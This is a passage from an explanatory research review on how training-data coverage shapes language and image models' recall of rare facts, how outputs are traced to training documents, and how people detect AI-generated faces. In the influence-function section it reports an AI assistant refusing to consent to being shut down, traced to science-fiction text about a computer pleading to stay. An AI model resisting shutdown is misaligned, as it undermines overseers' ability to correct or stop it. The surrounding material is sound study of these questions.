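A connection to a famous person can also help a model recognize a fact about an obscure one, depending on which name comes first in the question. In one experiment, He and colleagues asked the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 about real marriages between someone with at least 100,000 mentions and someone with fewer than 1,000. The model confirmed 71 percent of the marriages when asked whether the famous person was married to the obscure one, and 45 percent of the same marriages when the names were reversed. The researchers suspect this is because writers usually put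 the famous name first.

### Rare subjects in newer models

Extrapolating from BLOOM, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quintillion parameters to match people on rare facts, though elsewhere in the paper they mention a quadrillion. Both figures are far larger than any model in use, but models have improved without reaching that size. When answering directly, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of the Wikipedia facts tested by Calderon and colleagues, but only 11 to 12 percent when they could reason first. The questions differ from Kandpal's, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but a forecast based on parameter counts alone was clearly too pessimistic.

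The gap between common and rare subjects remains, at least in models from 2025. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) tested how factually models write at length about rivers, disasters and cars. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 for well-known subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 for rare ones. A smaller Llama model scored 0.58 for well-known rivers and 0.25 for rare ones. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with newer models, which may have narrowed the gap.

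*LLMpedia* (2026) reports more favourable results. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles, starting with one on the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in its own text. Of 1,000 articles picked at random, 433 were about subjects that have no Wikipedia article. Where the researchers found web evidence on these subjects, it supported 57.6 percent of the claims and contradicted only 0.6 percent. The other 41.8 percent were unverifiable.

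A follow-up, *LLMpedia* (2026), found that the share of GPT-5-mini's claims supported by evidence fell from 88.6 to 78.6 percent as Wikipedia coverage thinned. Yet among claims that evidence could confirm or refute, the share that were correct fell by no more than 1.1 points in any of the three models tested. *LLMpedia* concludes that the problem is missing evidence, not invention. That seems too generous, because an invented detail about an obscure subject would also be counted as unverifiable. The model also chose its own subjects, so the sample leaves out any it didn't link to.

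Search addresses the problem directly by supplying a document that contains the missing fact. When Kandpal and colleagues put the right Wikipedia paragraph into the prompt, GPT-Neo was as accurate on rare facts as on common ones, if not more so. Supplying three paragraphs found by an ordinary keyword search improved accuracy at every level of rarity, and most for the rarest facts.

However, search tools can also work less well for rare facts. Even the keyword search found the right paragraph slightly less often for them. Many newer tools match texts by learned similarity of meaning, and *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that these work best on names that were common in their training. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) notes that the evidence for rare facts is also often spread over several documents that may disagree, so finding one page may not be enough to establish the fact.

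Models have become much better at searching. On the long research tasks in *LongSearchEval* (2026), GPT-6.1-Sol scored 68.8, GPT-5.4 54.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 33.3. These scores do not separate rare subjects from common ones, so they cannot show whether the gap has closed.

### Wrong answers about obscure subjects

This evidence supports the coverage view of what a model can get right without help. But coverage is a poor guide to how convincing the model will be, because a model that lacks a fact may still answer precisely, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave exact but wrong birthdays.

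Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, explain how post-training can make this worse. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on questions and answers about either well-known or little-known facts. All the answers were correct, but the models trained on little-known facts later did 5 to 10 percent worse. According to Ghosal and colleagues, such training teaches a model to pay less attention to the name in a question and more to the type of question. When asked for someone's occupation, the model may reply "actor" even when its weights store the right answer.

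A wrong answer of this kind is plausible because it would be right for many other people. Experiments on persuasion would have to test whether accurate claims change more minds than inaccurate ones. But readers who check a claim about an obscure subject often have no better information than the model, because pages missing from the training data are likely to be missing from the search results too.

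## Whether a convincing output can be traced to particular training data

When a model guesses that an obscure person is an actor, the guess presumably comes from documents about other people, which a count of documents mentioning that person leaves out. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models recalled facts even though a search found no training document that mentioned both the subject and the answer.

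Even where counts predict success, they don't show which documents produced it. A much-mentioned person also tends to have a familiar name, a guessable nationality and many related facts in the data, any of which could contribute to the success. Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents all at once in their retraining test, so it shows only that those documents mattered as a group.

A document counts as a cause of an output if the output would have been different without it. If 500 articles give a politician's birthplace, deleting any one of them probably wouldn't change the model's answer. By this definition, no single article caused the answer, although together they did. Documents used late in training also affect a model more than earlier ones. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* points out that reshuffling the data and retraining tests something different from how a document affected one existing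 model, and that researchers often confuse the two.

### Searching for matching text

The approach that takes the least computation is to search the training data for the model's wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models in about 4.5 seconds per answer. Its index lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the index covers 3.2 billion documents, including the post-training data.

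OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, favouring long ones with unusual words, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives higher scores for shared words, especially rare ones.

In one example, the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and OLMoTrace matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model could have learned the phrase there or elsewhere, or put it together from more common pieces. Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the matching documents as causes of the output.

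This kind of search also fails when text is reworded. The 2026 study *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* tested this on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival tool at ranking the true source near the top. A persuasive argument that a model rewords from its training data would presumably be just as hard to match to its source.

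*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) comes closest to a search for the sources of arguments. It ran OLMoTrace on the OLMo 2 model's answers to moral questions and found that little of the text matched the training data. Of the tokens that did match, 86 percent were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and about 1 percent in the verdict. The verdicts were presumably short, which would make their share small anyway.

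### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how an output would change if one document counted slightly more in training. For a document *z* and a measurable output *f*, such as the log-probability of an answer, the formula is

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

Here *θ* is the model's weights and *L* is the loss, a penalty for predicting the document badly. The symbol ∇ marks a gradient, which lists how fast a quantity rises as each weight increases. Ignoring *H*, the influence is large and positive when the adjustment to the weights that helps the model predict the document also raises *f*.

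*H* is the Hessian, a table of how quickly the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. In directions where the gradient changes quickly, the rest of the data keeps the weights close to their current values, because moving them would worsen many other predictions. Multiplying by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, shrinks a document's effect in those directions and enlarges it in directions where the data constrains the weights less.

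Suppose a model has a single weight, its estimate of a person's age, and is trained on two documents. Document A gives the age as 30 and document B gives it as 50. If the loss is half the squared error, training settles on 40. The gradient of the loss is 40 − 30 = 10 for A and 40 − 50 = −10 for B. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient of *f* is also 1 because *f* is the estimate itself. The influence of B is −1 × 1 × (−10) = 10, and the influence of A is −1 × 1 × 10 = −10.

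The predicted effect of deleting a document is its influence divided by the number of documents, with the sign reversed. Deleting B should therefore lower the estimate by 5, from 40 to 35, but retraining on A alone gives 30. The formula predicts only half the drop because it assumes a tiny adjustment, and B is half the data. With 1,000 documents, the error in this simple model would be 0.1 percent of the actual change.

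The example also shows why the Hessian is needed. If the loss were four times as large, both gradients would be too, but the best estimate would still be 40 and deleting B would still lower it to 30. The Hessian would be 4, and dividing by it would bring the influence of B back from 40 to 10.

Language models don't meet the formula's assumptions, because developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum and many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well. The Hessian of a model with 52 billion weights would also have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to compute, so researchers use approximations.

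### Influential documents in larger models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to four research models at Anthropic with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For most outputs, they scored at least 10 million passages, a fraction of the pretraining data. One output was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top 20 passages only shared short strings of words with the refusal, such as one about a government with "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top passage came from a science fiction story in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert.

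Training text also influenced output in other languages more strongly in the larger models, so English pages may help a model write in a language with few web pages. Model size mattered less for simple facts, where the top 100 passages often contained the needed information at every size.

No single training passage had much influence on an output. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of passages supplied between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the output. Grosse and colleagues plotted passages' influence scores for eight outputs. A score of 1 would mean that one more copy of a passage multiplies the probability of the output by about 2.7. No passage reached 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare.

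Word order had a surprisingly large effect. A training passage had substantial influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. This fits He and colleagues' finding that a model confirmed more marriages when the question put the famous name first.

Grosse and colleagues used only pretrained models to trace outputs, although many of the outputs came from a larger assistant that had also gone through post-training. Their scores indicate where a model could have learned to produce such a reply, but not why the assistant gave it.

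### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and traced 5,415 facts through all 365 million of its passages. They compared TrackStar, their version of an influence function, with BM25 and with Gecko, which matches texts by meaning. A classifier checked whether any of a method's top ten passages stated the fact. The researchers also trained the model for one more step on each of these passages and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

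| Method | Facts stated in at least one top-ten passage | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The passages with the most influence on the model often did not state the fact. The model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage TrackStar ranked highest was about a California professor named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have guessed from the Ethiopian first name. Such partial matches were more common for rarer facts, so a correct answer about an obscure person is weak evidence that the person was in the training data.

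The probability test probably favours TrackStar, because both depend on the direction in which a passage shifts the model's weights. The mismatch also shrank as models grew and trained for longer, so it may be smaller in current models.

### What happens when researchers remove the data

Retraining a model without particular documents directly tests whether they influenced it. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same collection without a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They kept the cases in which only the model trained on the full collection had learned the fact or pattern, and checked whether influence functions gave high scores to the sentences they had removed. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern.

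Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, left single examples out of one step of a training run and compared the real effects with the estimated ones. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, an existing method scored between 0.37 and 0.48. A corrected version, which accounted for the exact rule used to adjust the weights in training, scored between 0.73 and 0.84. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the corrected version scored between 0.28 and 0.67, depending on the size of each adjustment. These methods also need a record of the training run, which outsiders rarely have.

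Results are worse when researchers use the scores to change a model's behaviour. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for fine-tuning examples that affected whether four open models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence scores to select 2.5 percent of the examples, then either deleted them or doubled their weight. Neither deleting nor reweighting reliably had the predicted effect. Rewriting the responses in the same examples did change the behaviour, and by more than rewriting random ones, so the scores were still useful for choosing which examples to rewrite.

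*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with toxic language. In one experiment, removing the 10 percent of documents scored as most influential on toxic output reduced toxicity by no more than 10 percent. Part of those scores came from common function words and isolated words in harmless text.

The result also depends on the tracing method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Agreement on document rankings was moderate among methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, and low between methods that used different kinds. Two investigators using different methods could therefore trace the same output to different documents without either making a mistake.

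### Invented facts with a known source

Researchers usually don't know which documents a tracing method should find for a real fact. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) avoided this problem by using invented facts, which the model could have learned only from documents supplied for the experiment.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to test when tracing fails. The researchers taught a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters about made-up computer functions, each of which returned a fixed value. An influence method called TRAK recovered about 90 percent of the right documents when each function had one document, but less than 10 percent when each had 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC, the method Grosse and colleagues used, fell from 70 to 45 percent. This makes the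 coverage view harder to test, because famous people are the ones with many differently worded documents.

Yu and colleagues found that the useful evidence was in a few tokens of each document, and that averaging over the whole document obscured it. Recovery rose by 35 to 72 percentage points when they counted only the highest-scoring tokens and changed the loss so that words the model already predicted confidently still counted. BM25, a keyword search method, did well without these changes because it could match each function's unique name, but a persuasive style has no such name.

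In *DataDignity* (2026), Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier trained nine open models on articles from a fictional encyclopedia. Their purpose-built scoring program had an average recall of 52 percent within its top ten results, compared with 37 percent for the best existing search method. The program is better at finding an article that supports an answer, but TrackStar's results show that this may not be the article that most affected the model.

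### Persuasive arguments and dialect

No published study appears to have traced persuasive arguments or dialect imitation to particular pretraining documents. The closest work on imitation concerns literary style. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 2 million tokens of books from the online library Project Gutenberg. They adjusted the model towards and away from a passage it had written, and looked for the training excerpts whose loss changed most. Removing up to 100 of those excerpts and retraining made the model worse at predicting the passage than removing excerpts chosen by other methods did. They ran this test on only four passages. The influence on style seemed to come from many excerpts at once.

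Dialect may be harder to trace, because models learn some grammar indirectly. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment that removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training data. The models still learned the pattern from related phrases. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to look for such indirect evidence. A model might likewise learn some features of a dialect from text outside that dialect, and a search for dialect documents would miss their source.

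The evidence on persuasion concerns stages of training. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of claims and arguments made its texts about 0.3 standard deviations more persuasive. This supports the adaptation view but does not show which pretraining pages, if any, supplied the arguments. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) measures the political leaning of documents but does not trace outputs to them.

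*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that might help with both subjects. It scores training examples by their influence on a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery. Ordinary influence functions instead start from a single output and tend to return text with similar wording. In tests of the new method, removing high-scoring fine-tuning examples and retraining weakened the trait. A researcher could try the same with a dialect or a style of argument, though pretraining collections are far larger than the fine-tuning sets used.

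### What remains inference for closed models

Corpus search requires the training data, influence functions also require the model's weights, and retraining requires the data and the means to train again. Outsiders have none of these for closed models, so they have to infer the training data's contribution from the models' outputs.

Some outputs can be traced to training data more confidently than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced *1984* almost word for word, which could hardly happen unless its training data contained the text, although outsiders can't tell which copies were used. Kramer and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT draws celebrities well because it was trained on many photographs of them. This inference is less secure, since a general skill with faces or later training could have the same result. Vargiu and Nai infer that AI persuasion exploits uneven knowledge, but their inference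 is weaker still, since post-training could also have contributed to the difference in accuracy they cite.

The correlation between a language's share of pages and translation quality is also indirect evidence. Given this correlation, thin coverage probably makes models translate worse, but it can't establish that any particular closed model would translate Tagalog better if its developer had added more Tagalog pages.

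## Faces of well-known people

Faces are one of the few subjects on which outsiders can compare a model's output with a count of its training examples. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators, were trained on the LAION collections, whose captions anyone can search. Researchers can count a person's captioned photographs and check how well the model draws that person from the name alone. Psychologists have separately tested whether viewers mistake AI-made faces for photographs, but mostly with other generators, so connecting the two kinds of evidence takes some inference.

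### Estimating the imitation threshold

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, looked for the smallest number of training images from which a model can produce a recognizable likeness of a person or a painter's style. They call this number the imitation threshold. (The likeness scores for celebrities and politicians described earlier come from the same study, under its other title, *How Many Images Does It Take?*)

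The direct way to find the threshold would be to train one model with 100 photographs of a person, another with 200, and so on until a likeness appeared. The researchers estimated that this would cost about $10 million for one person with 100,000 photographs. Instead, they compared different people in finished models. They reasoned that a singer with 300 photographs in the data shows what would have happened with an actor if the data had contained only 300 of the actor.

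The researchers picked 400 celebrities and 400 politicians and searched image captions for each name. Captions can name someone who isn't in the picture, as some captions naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, do. To check for this, the researchers gathered up to ten reference photographs of each person and used face-recognition software to compare them with up to 100,000 captioned images. The software converts each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for photographs of the same person. On average, only 60 percent of the images whose captions mentioned a person or style showed that person or style. Each person's count is the number of captions naming them multiplied by the share of checked images that show them, so a senator named in 10,000 captions who appears in 60 percent of the checked images has a count of 6,000.

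Each model then generated 1,000 images of each person, 200 from each of five prompts such as "Close-up headshot of X". Face-recognition software compared these images with the training photographs, giving a score near 0 for unrelated faces and 1 for identical embeddings. A person's likeness score is the average of these comparisons. The highest was only about 0.5, partly because even two real photographs of the same person get modest scores.

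Finally, Verma and colleagues sorted the people by number of training images and ran a change-detection program, which finds where the average score shifts. Suppose eight people have 5, 20, 60, 150, 400, 900, 3,000 and 10,000 images, and score 0.01, 0.02, 0.00, 0.03, 0.21, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.26. The program splits the list so that the scores in each part are as close as possible to that part's average. Splitting between the fourth and fifth people gives averages of 0.015 and 0.24, with every score within 0.03 of its part's average. Any other split would mix low scores with high ones, so the estimated threshold is 400 images. In a long list the program may find several such shifts, and the researchers used the first as the threshold.

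For versions 1.1 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, which learned from 2.3 billion images with English captions, the threshold was 364 images for celebrities and 234 for politicians. For version 2.1, which learned from 5.85 billion images with captions in many languages, the thresholds were 527 and 369. These are tiny shares of the data, since 364 images is about one in every 6 million in the smaller collection. Art styles had thresholds between 112 and 241, and the low end of that range seems to conflict with the paper's conclusion that models cannot imitate anything with fewer than 200 training images.

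Politicians probably needed fewer images because their photographs were easier to learn from. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians had about twice as many pictures of them alone. The researchers suspect that version 2.1 needed more images because it has a different text encoder, the part that converts a prompt into numbers for the image generator. They found nearly the same threshold for politicians in versions 1.1 to 1.5, which supports this explanation. But versions 1.1 and 1.5 share a training collection as well as an encoder, so version 2.1's larger collection could also have had an effect. If image models forget between encounters as language models do, 364 photographs spread through a larger collection would have less effect.

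### How precise the threshold is

Fifteen people checked the software's judgement by comparing 100 generated pictures of 40 celebrities with real photographs and rating the resemblance from 1 to 5. Half of the celebrities had image counts below the threshold. The ratings closely matched the software's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.85. When the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as a likeness, the ratings agreed with the threshold in 82.5 percent of cases. This is good evidence that the models draw celebrities with high image counts better than those with low counts, but weak evidence for 364 as the threshold. A threshold of 250 or 500 would have sorted the 40 celebrities in almost the same way, unless many of them had counts between those numbers.

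The method also assumes that people in the same group are interchangeable apart from their number of images. To test this, Verma and colleagues compared people whose counts differed by fewer than ten images and found an average difference in likeness of 0.0007 for celebrities. However, the averages for art styles are negative, so positive and negative differences apparently cancel, and an average near zero could hide large differences between individuals. The researchers also treat the similar thresholds for celebrities and politicians as a sign of accuracy, since the gap is a minute fraction of the whole collection. But the gap is large relative to the thresholds themselves, because the higher one, 364, is more than one and a half times the lower one, 234.

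Another assumption is that likeness jumps at some point instead of rising smoothly. If the eight people in the example had scored 0.00, 0.04, 0.08 and so on up to 0.28, the best single cut would still fall between the fourth and fifth, and the program could again report a threshold of 400. The researchers report a large jump in their scores, but in the image-recognition study described earlier, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of examples. The threshold is probably best read as the region where a likeness starts to become noticeable, so a model might still be able to draw someone with 350 photographs.

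Some people scored surprisingly high for their number of images. The British actor Thandiwe Newton had only 172 images but scored 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. Many captions used the name Thandie Newton, and adding those images brought her total to 12,349. Other names or spellings explained most of these cases, so there is little sign that these models learned faces from a handful of pictures.

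Some people with many images still scored low. Cacee Cobb, an American television personality, had 706 images but was alone in only six of them, which may explain her low score. Sofia Hellqvist, now Princess Sofia of Sweden, was alone in 67 of 1,296. Verma and colleagues suspect that a model has trouble connecting a name with the right face in a group, though they found no single explanation for all such cases. Their third assumption, that a model learns equally from every image of a person, therefore looks wrong. This matters for ordinary people, whose few captioned photographs are often of groups, such as weddings, teams and school classes. However, the threshold applies only to pretraining, and a user can get around it by adapting an image model to a private person's photographs.

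### Likeness across levels of fame

*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, covers a wider range of people. Its 1,269 subjects all have English Wikipedia pages, and they range from the singer Shakira to people whose pages had about ten views on 1 January 2026. The researchers gave four open models only the people's names: two versions of Stable Diffusion XL, from 2023, and two of Flux, a family released in 2024 by Black Forest Labs. Each model generated four images of each person, and face-recognition software compared them with the person's Wikipedia photograph.

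Likeness rose with the logarithm of page views in all four models. The correlation was between 0.36 and 0.53, so page views accounted for roughly 13 to 28 percent of the variation in likeness. The effect of training coverage may well be stronger, because a single day's page views are a noisy measure of fame, and He and colleagues found that a subject's prominence in a public database poorly predicted how often the subject appeared in training text.

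Alper and colleagues also paired each real name with an invented one of similar spelling, such as Jolie Fuster for Jodie Foster. When a model has not learned a name, it still draws a plausible face, based on whatever the name suggests about sex, ethnicity and age. Its four attempts tend to show four different people, whereas four pictures of a film star tend to show the same person. In the best case, a program that used such patterns could tell the more famous half of the names from their invented counterparts with 90 percent accuracy. For the least famous tenth, it did about as well as guessing. Even those people have Wikipedia pages, so the models are unlikely to have learned the faces of most people without one.

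The newer Flux models have 12 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Stable Diffusion XL, but they reproduced famous faces less faithfully. For the actor Casey Wilson, the likeness score was above 0.37 in both Stable Diffusion models and below 0.07 in both Flux models. Users have speculated that Flux's developers rewrote the captions on the training images or removed people's names from them. If they did, a celebrity's thousands of labelled photographs on the web would have reached the model as pictures of an unnamed person. Likeness is hard to predict from the web alone because developers can remove the link between a name and a face while keeping all the pictures.

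Software scores are also less reliable for comparing groups of people. Alper and colleagues asked people to rate how closely the generated faces of 100 of the celebrities resembled their photographs. These ratings correlated with the software's scores at 0.74 for White faces, 0.44 for Black faces and 0.36 for Asian faces. A lower score for an Asian celebrity may therefore reflect the software as much as the training data.

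### AI faces that people judge more real than photographs

None of these scores measures whether viewers would mistake the pictures for photographs. The clearest evidence of how training data affects this comes from faces of people who don't exist, where likeness to a real person isn't a factor.

About 69 percent of the faces used to train StyleGAN2, a face generator that many psychologists have used, were White. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, suspected that this imbalance would make its White faces especially convincing. They first reanalysed an experiment by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid in which 315 people had judged faces of several ethnicities. Participants called 69.5 percent of the White AI faces human, compared with 52.2 percent of the photographs of White people. For other faces, the figures were 50.5 percent for AI faces and 51.3 percent for photographs.

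Miller and colleagues then showed White AI faces and photographs to 124 White Americans and found the same effect. Participants judged 65.9 percent of the AI faces and 51.1 percent of the photographs to be human. The three faces they most often took for human were all AI-made. Participants who made more mistakes about AI faces were also more confident in their answers.

The proposed explanation is based on face-space theory, which says that people perceive each face by how far it differs from an average face. Generators tend to reproduce the most common features of their training data, so their faces should be closer to the average. To test this, the researchers asked another 610 people to rate the same faces on 14 qualities, without telling them that any were AI-made. They rated the AI faces as more average, more familiar, better proportioned and less memorable. Viewers in the earlier experiment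 had tended to treat good proportions and familiarity as signs of a real person, which misled them. A program that used all 14 ratings correctly sorted 94 percent of the faces as real or AI-made, so viewers had perceived useful differences but misread them.

This supports the coverage view, but nobody varied the training data. Miller and colleagues suggest comparing a generator trained on equal numbers of faces from each ethnic group with generators trained on each group separately. Until someone does, some other difference between the sets of pictures could be responsible. The figures from Miller and colleagues also suggest that AI faces need little coverage to pass as human. Non-White faces made up only 31 percent of the training data, yet the non-White AI faces passed as human as often as photographs did. The extra White faces in the data apparently made StyleGAN2's White faces pass more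 often than photographs.

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found no such effect. They showed 172 people 20 photographs and 20 AI-generated faces. The faces were Black, East Asian, South Asian and White. The AI faces were made with Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which creates a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Participants classified 65.5 percent of the faces correctly, calling about 74 percent of the photographs and 43 percent of the AI faces real. They also rated the AI faces as slightly more distinctive than the photographs, the opposite of what Miller and colleagues had found.

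Ivory and colleagues suggest that diffusion models may produce more varied faces than StyleGAN2 does. They also suggest that the effect may depend on viewers and faces being of the same race. Everyone in the 2023 experiment was White and judged White faces, whereas about half of Ivory and colleagues' participants were Black and fewer than a third were White. The evidence for this second suggestion is thin, since White and non-White participants did not differ significantly in how they judged White faces in the data that Miller and colleagues reanalysed.

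Two other experiments suggest that both explanations are incomplete. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) used only White faces, and its 54 participants still classified about 65 percent of them correctly. The faces were in greyscale with the hair cropped out, and participants had already seen each one twice in earlier tasks, which may have helped. By contrast, Kramer and colleagues made invented faces from four ethnic groups with ChatGPT and DALL·E, which they describe as a diffusion model, and their participants judged those faces to be real more often than they did photographs.

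| Experiment | AI faces | AI faces judged real | Photographs judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, reanalysis | StyleGAN2, White | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| Miller and colleagues, reanalysis | StyleGAN2, other ethnicities | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| Miller and colleagues, new experiment | StyleGAN2, White | 65.9% | 51.1% |
| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT with DALL·E, four ethnic groups | about 80% | about 62% |
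| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly, four ethnic groups | about 43% | about 74% |
| Sulimani and colleagues | Generated Photos (a website), White, greyscale | about 35% | about 65% |

Preparation may explain part of the conflict. Ivory and colleagues first showed participants labelled examples of real and AI faces and told them whether their practice answers were right. Gray, Davis and colleagues tested the effect of similar help in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025). They used StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2, and three quarters of the faces in their study were White. Without training, ordinary participants spotted only about 30 percent of the AI faces, and super-recognizers, people exceptionally good at recognizing faces, spotted 41 percent. A lesson of about five minutes, which pointed out faults such as a tooth in the middle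 of the mouth and gave feedback on ten practice faces, significantly improved both groups' performance.

The selection of pictures matters too. Miller and colleagues used AI faces without obvious faults, as a careful fraudster would. Kramer and colleagues adjusted the colour, brightness and blur of each AI picture to match a particular photograph. Viewing time is a less likely explanation, because the participants who did well with Firefly faces saw each one for only 2.75 seconds.

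The training-data explanation is still plausible for StyleGAN2, but it does not extend easily to other generators. Ivory and colleagues cite further work in which a face's closeness to the average did not reliably predict how real it looked, for either generative adversarial networks or diffusion models. Researchers don't know how many faces of each ethnicity Firefly or DALL·E learned from, so they can't tell whether the differences between these experiments have anything to do with coverage.

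### Whether knowing a face protects the viewer

A viewer who knows the person in a picture can compare it with what they remember of that person. Kramer and colleagues tested how much this helps in four experiments with different participants.

| What participants saw | Participants | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture of an unknown or invented person | 110 | 43% | 50% |
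| One picture of a celebrity | 115 | 52% | 50% |
| One picture of a celebrity between two labelled photographs | 127 | 58% | 50% |
| Three unlabelled pictures of a celebrity, at most one AI-made | 120 | 41% | 25% |

For the celebrity experiments, the researchers collected photographs of 100 internationally famous people, mostly Hollywood actors. They gave each photograph to ChatGPT and asked for a new picture of the same person in a different pose. Participants saw each picture with the celebrity's name, judged whether the picture was real, and then rated from 1 to 7 how well they had known the face beforehand.

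With a single picture, participants did no better than guessing. The statistical model estimated that people who did not know a face at all would correctly accept 59 percent of its photographs and spot 34 percent of its fakes. For people who knew the face very well, the estimates were 79 and 29 percent. Familiarity therefore improved overall accuracy from about 47 to 54 percent, entirely because people accepted more of the genuine photographs. They were slightly worse at spotting fakes, though the uncertainty range for that estimate includes no effect.

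Familiarity seems to have made people readier to accept any picture of a celebrity. Of the two effects of familiarity that the researchers had considered, this fits tolerance of small errors better than sensitivity to them. Kramer and colleagues point out that studies of fake videos have found a clearer benefit from familiarity, perhaps because a video also gives viewers speech and lip movements to judge. (Whether people can spot a fake of a familiar voice is a related question for the next section.)

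Comparison photographs helped participants much more than memory did. With a genuine, labelled photograph on each side of the picture, they spotted 56 percent of the fakes, up from 32 percent. The comparison also made them more suspicious of genuine pictures, and they accepted 62 percent of those, down from 70 percent. Anyone can find genuine photographs of a film star in seconds, so fakes of celebrities are often easier to check than fakes of private people.

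That advantage shrinks when viewers don't know which photographs to trust. In the fourth experiment, participants saw three unlabelled pictures and had to pick out the fake or say there was none. When there was a fake, they found it in 33 percent of trials, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. After allowing for differences between participants and between celebrities, the researchers estimated the rate at 26 percent. Familiarity did help, raising the estimated rate from 22 percent for unknown faces to 31 percent for very familiar ones. Viewers would probably have similar difficulty with internet search results that mixed real and AI-made pictures.

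### Why these experiments cannot isolate coverage

Testing Kramer and colleagues' suggestion that online prevalence predicts realism requires comparing people who have many training images with people who have few. Their experiments don't allow this comparison, because all 100 celebrities were very famous. Nearly all of them presumably have far more captioned photographs than the few hundred at which Stable Diffusion began to produce likenesses, so differences in coverage among them would probably have little effect on realism.

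ChatGPT also received a photograph of each celebrity without a name, because it refused requests that named celebrities. A good result could therefore come from the photograph, from what the model had learned about the person in pretraining, or both. The model may well have recognized some of the faces, because it occasionally refused to draw some people, such as Tom Hanks, even without a name. The researchers replaced those people with others. To measure the contribution of pretraining, they would have needed to repeat the test with similar photographs of unknown people and have those people's acquaintances judge the new pictures.

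Viewers accepted about 80 percent of the faces as real in the experiment on invented faces, and 68 percent of the fake celebrities in the first experiment on celebrities. This gap would be expected if familiar faces are harder to fake, but it could also come from the style of photograph, since the invented faces imitated ordinary photographs from the website Flickr and the celebrity pictures imitated publicity shots. Another possible explanation is the additional requirement that a celebrity's picture resemble the celebrity.

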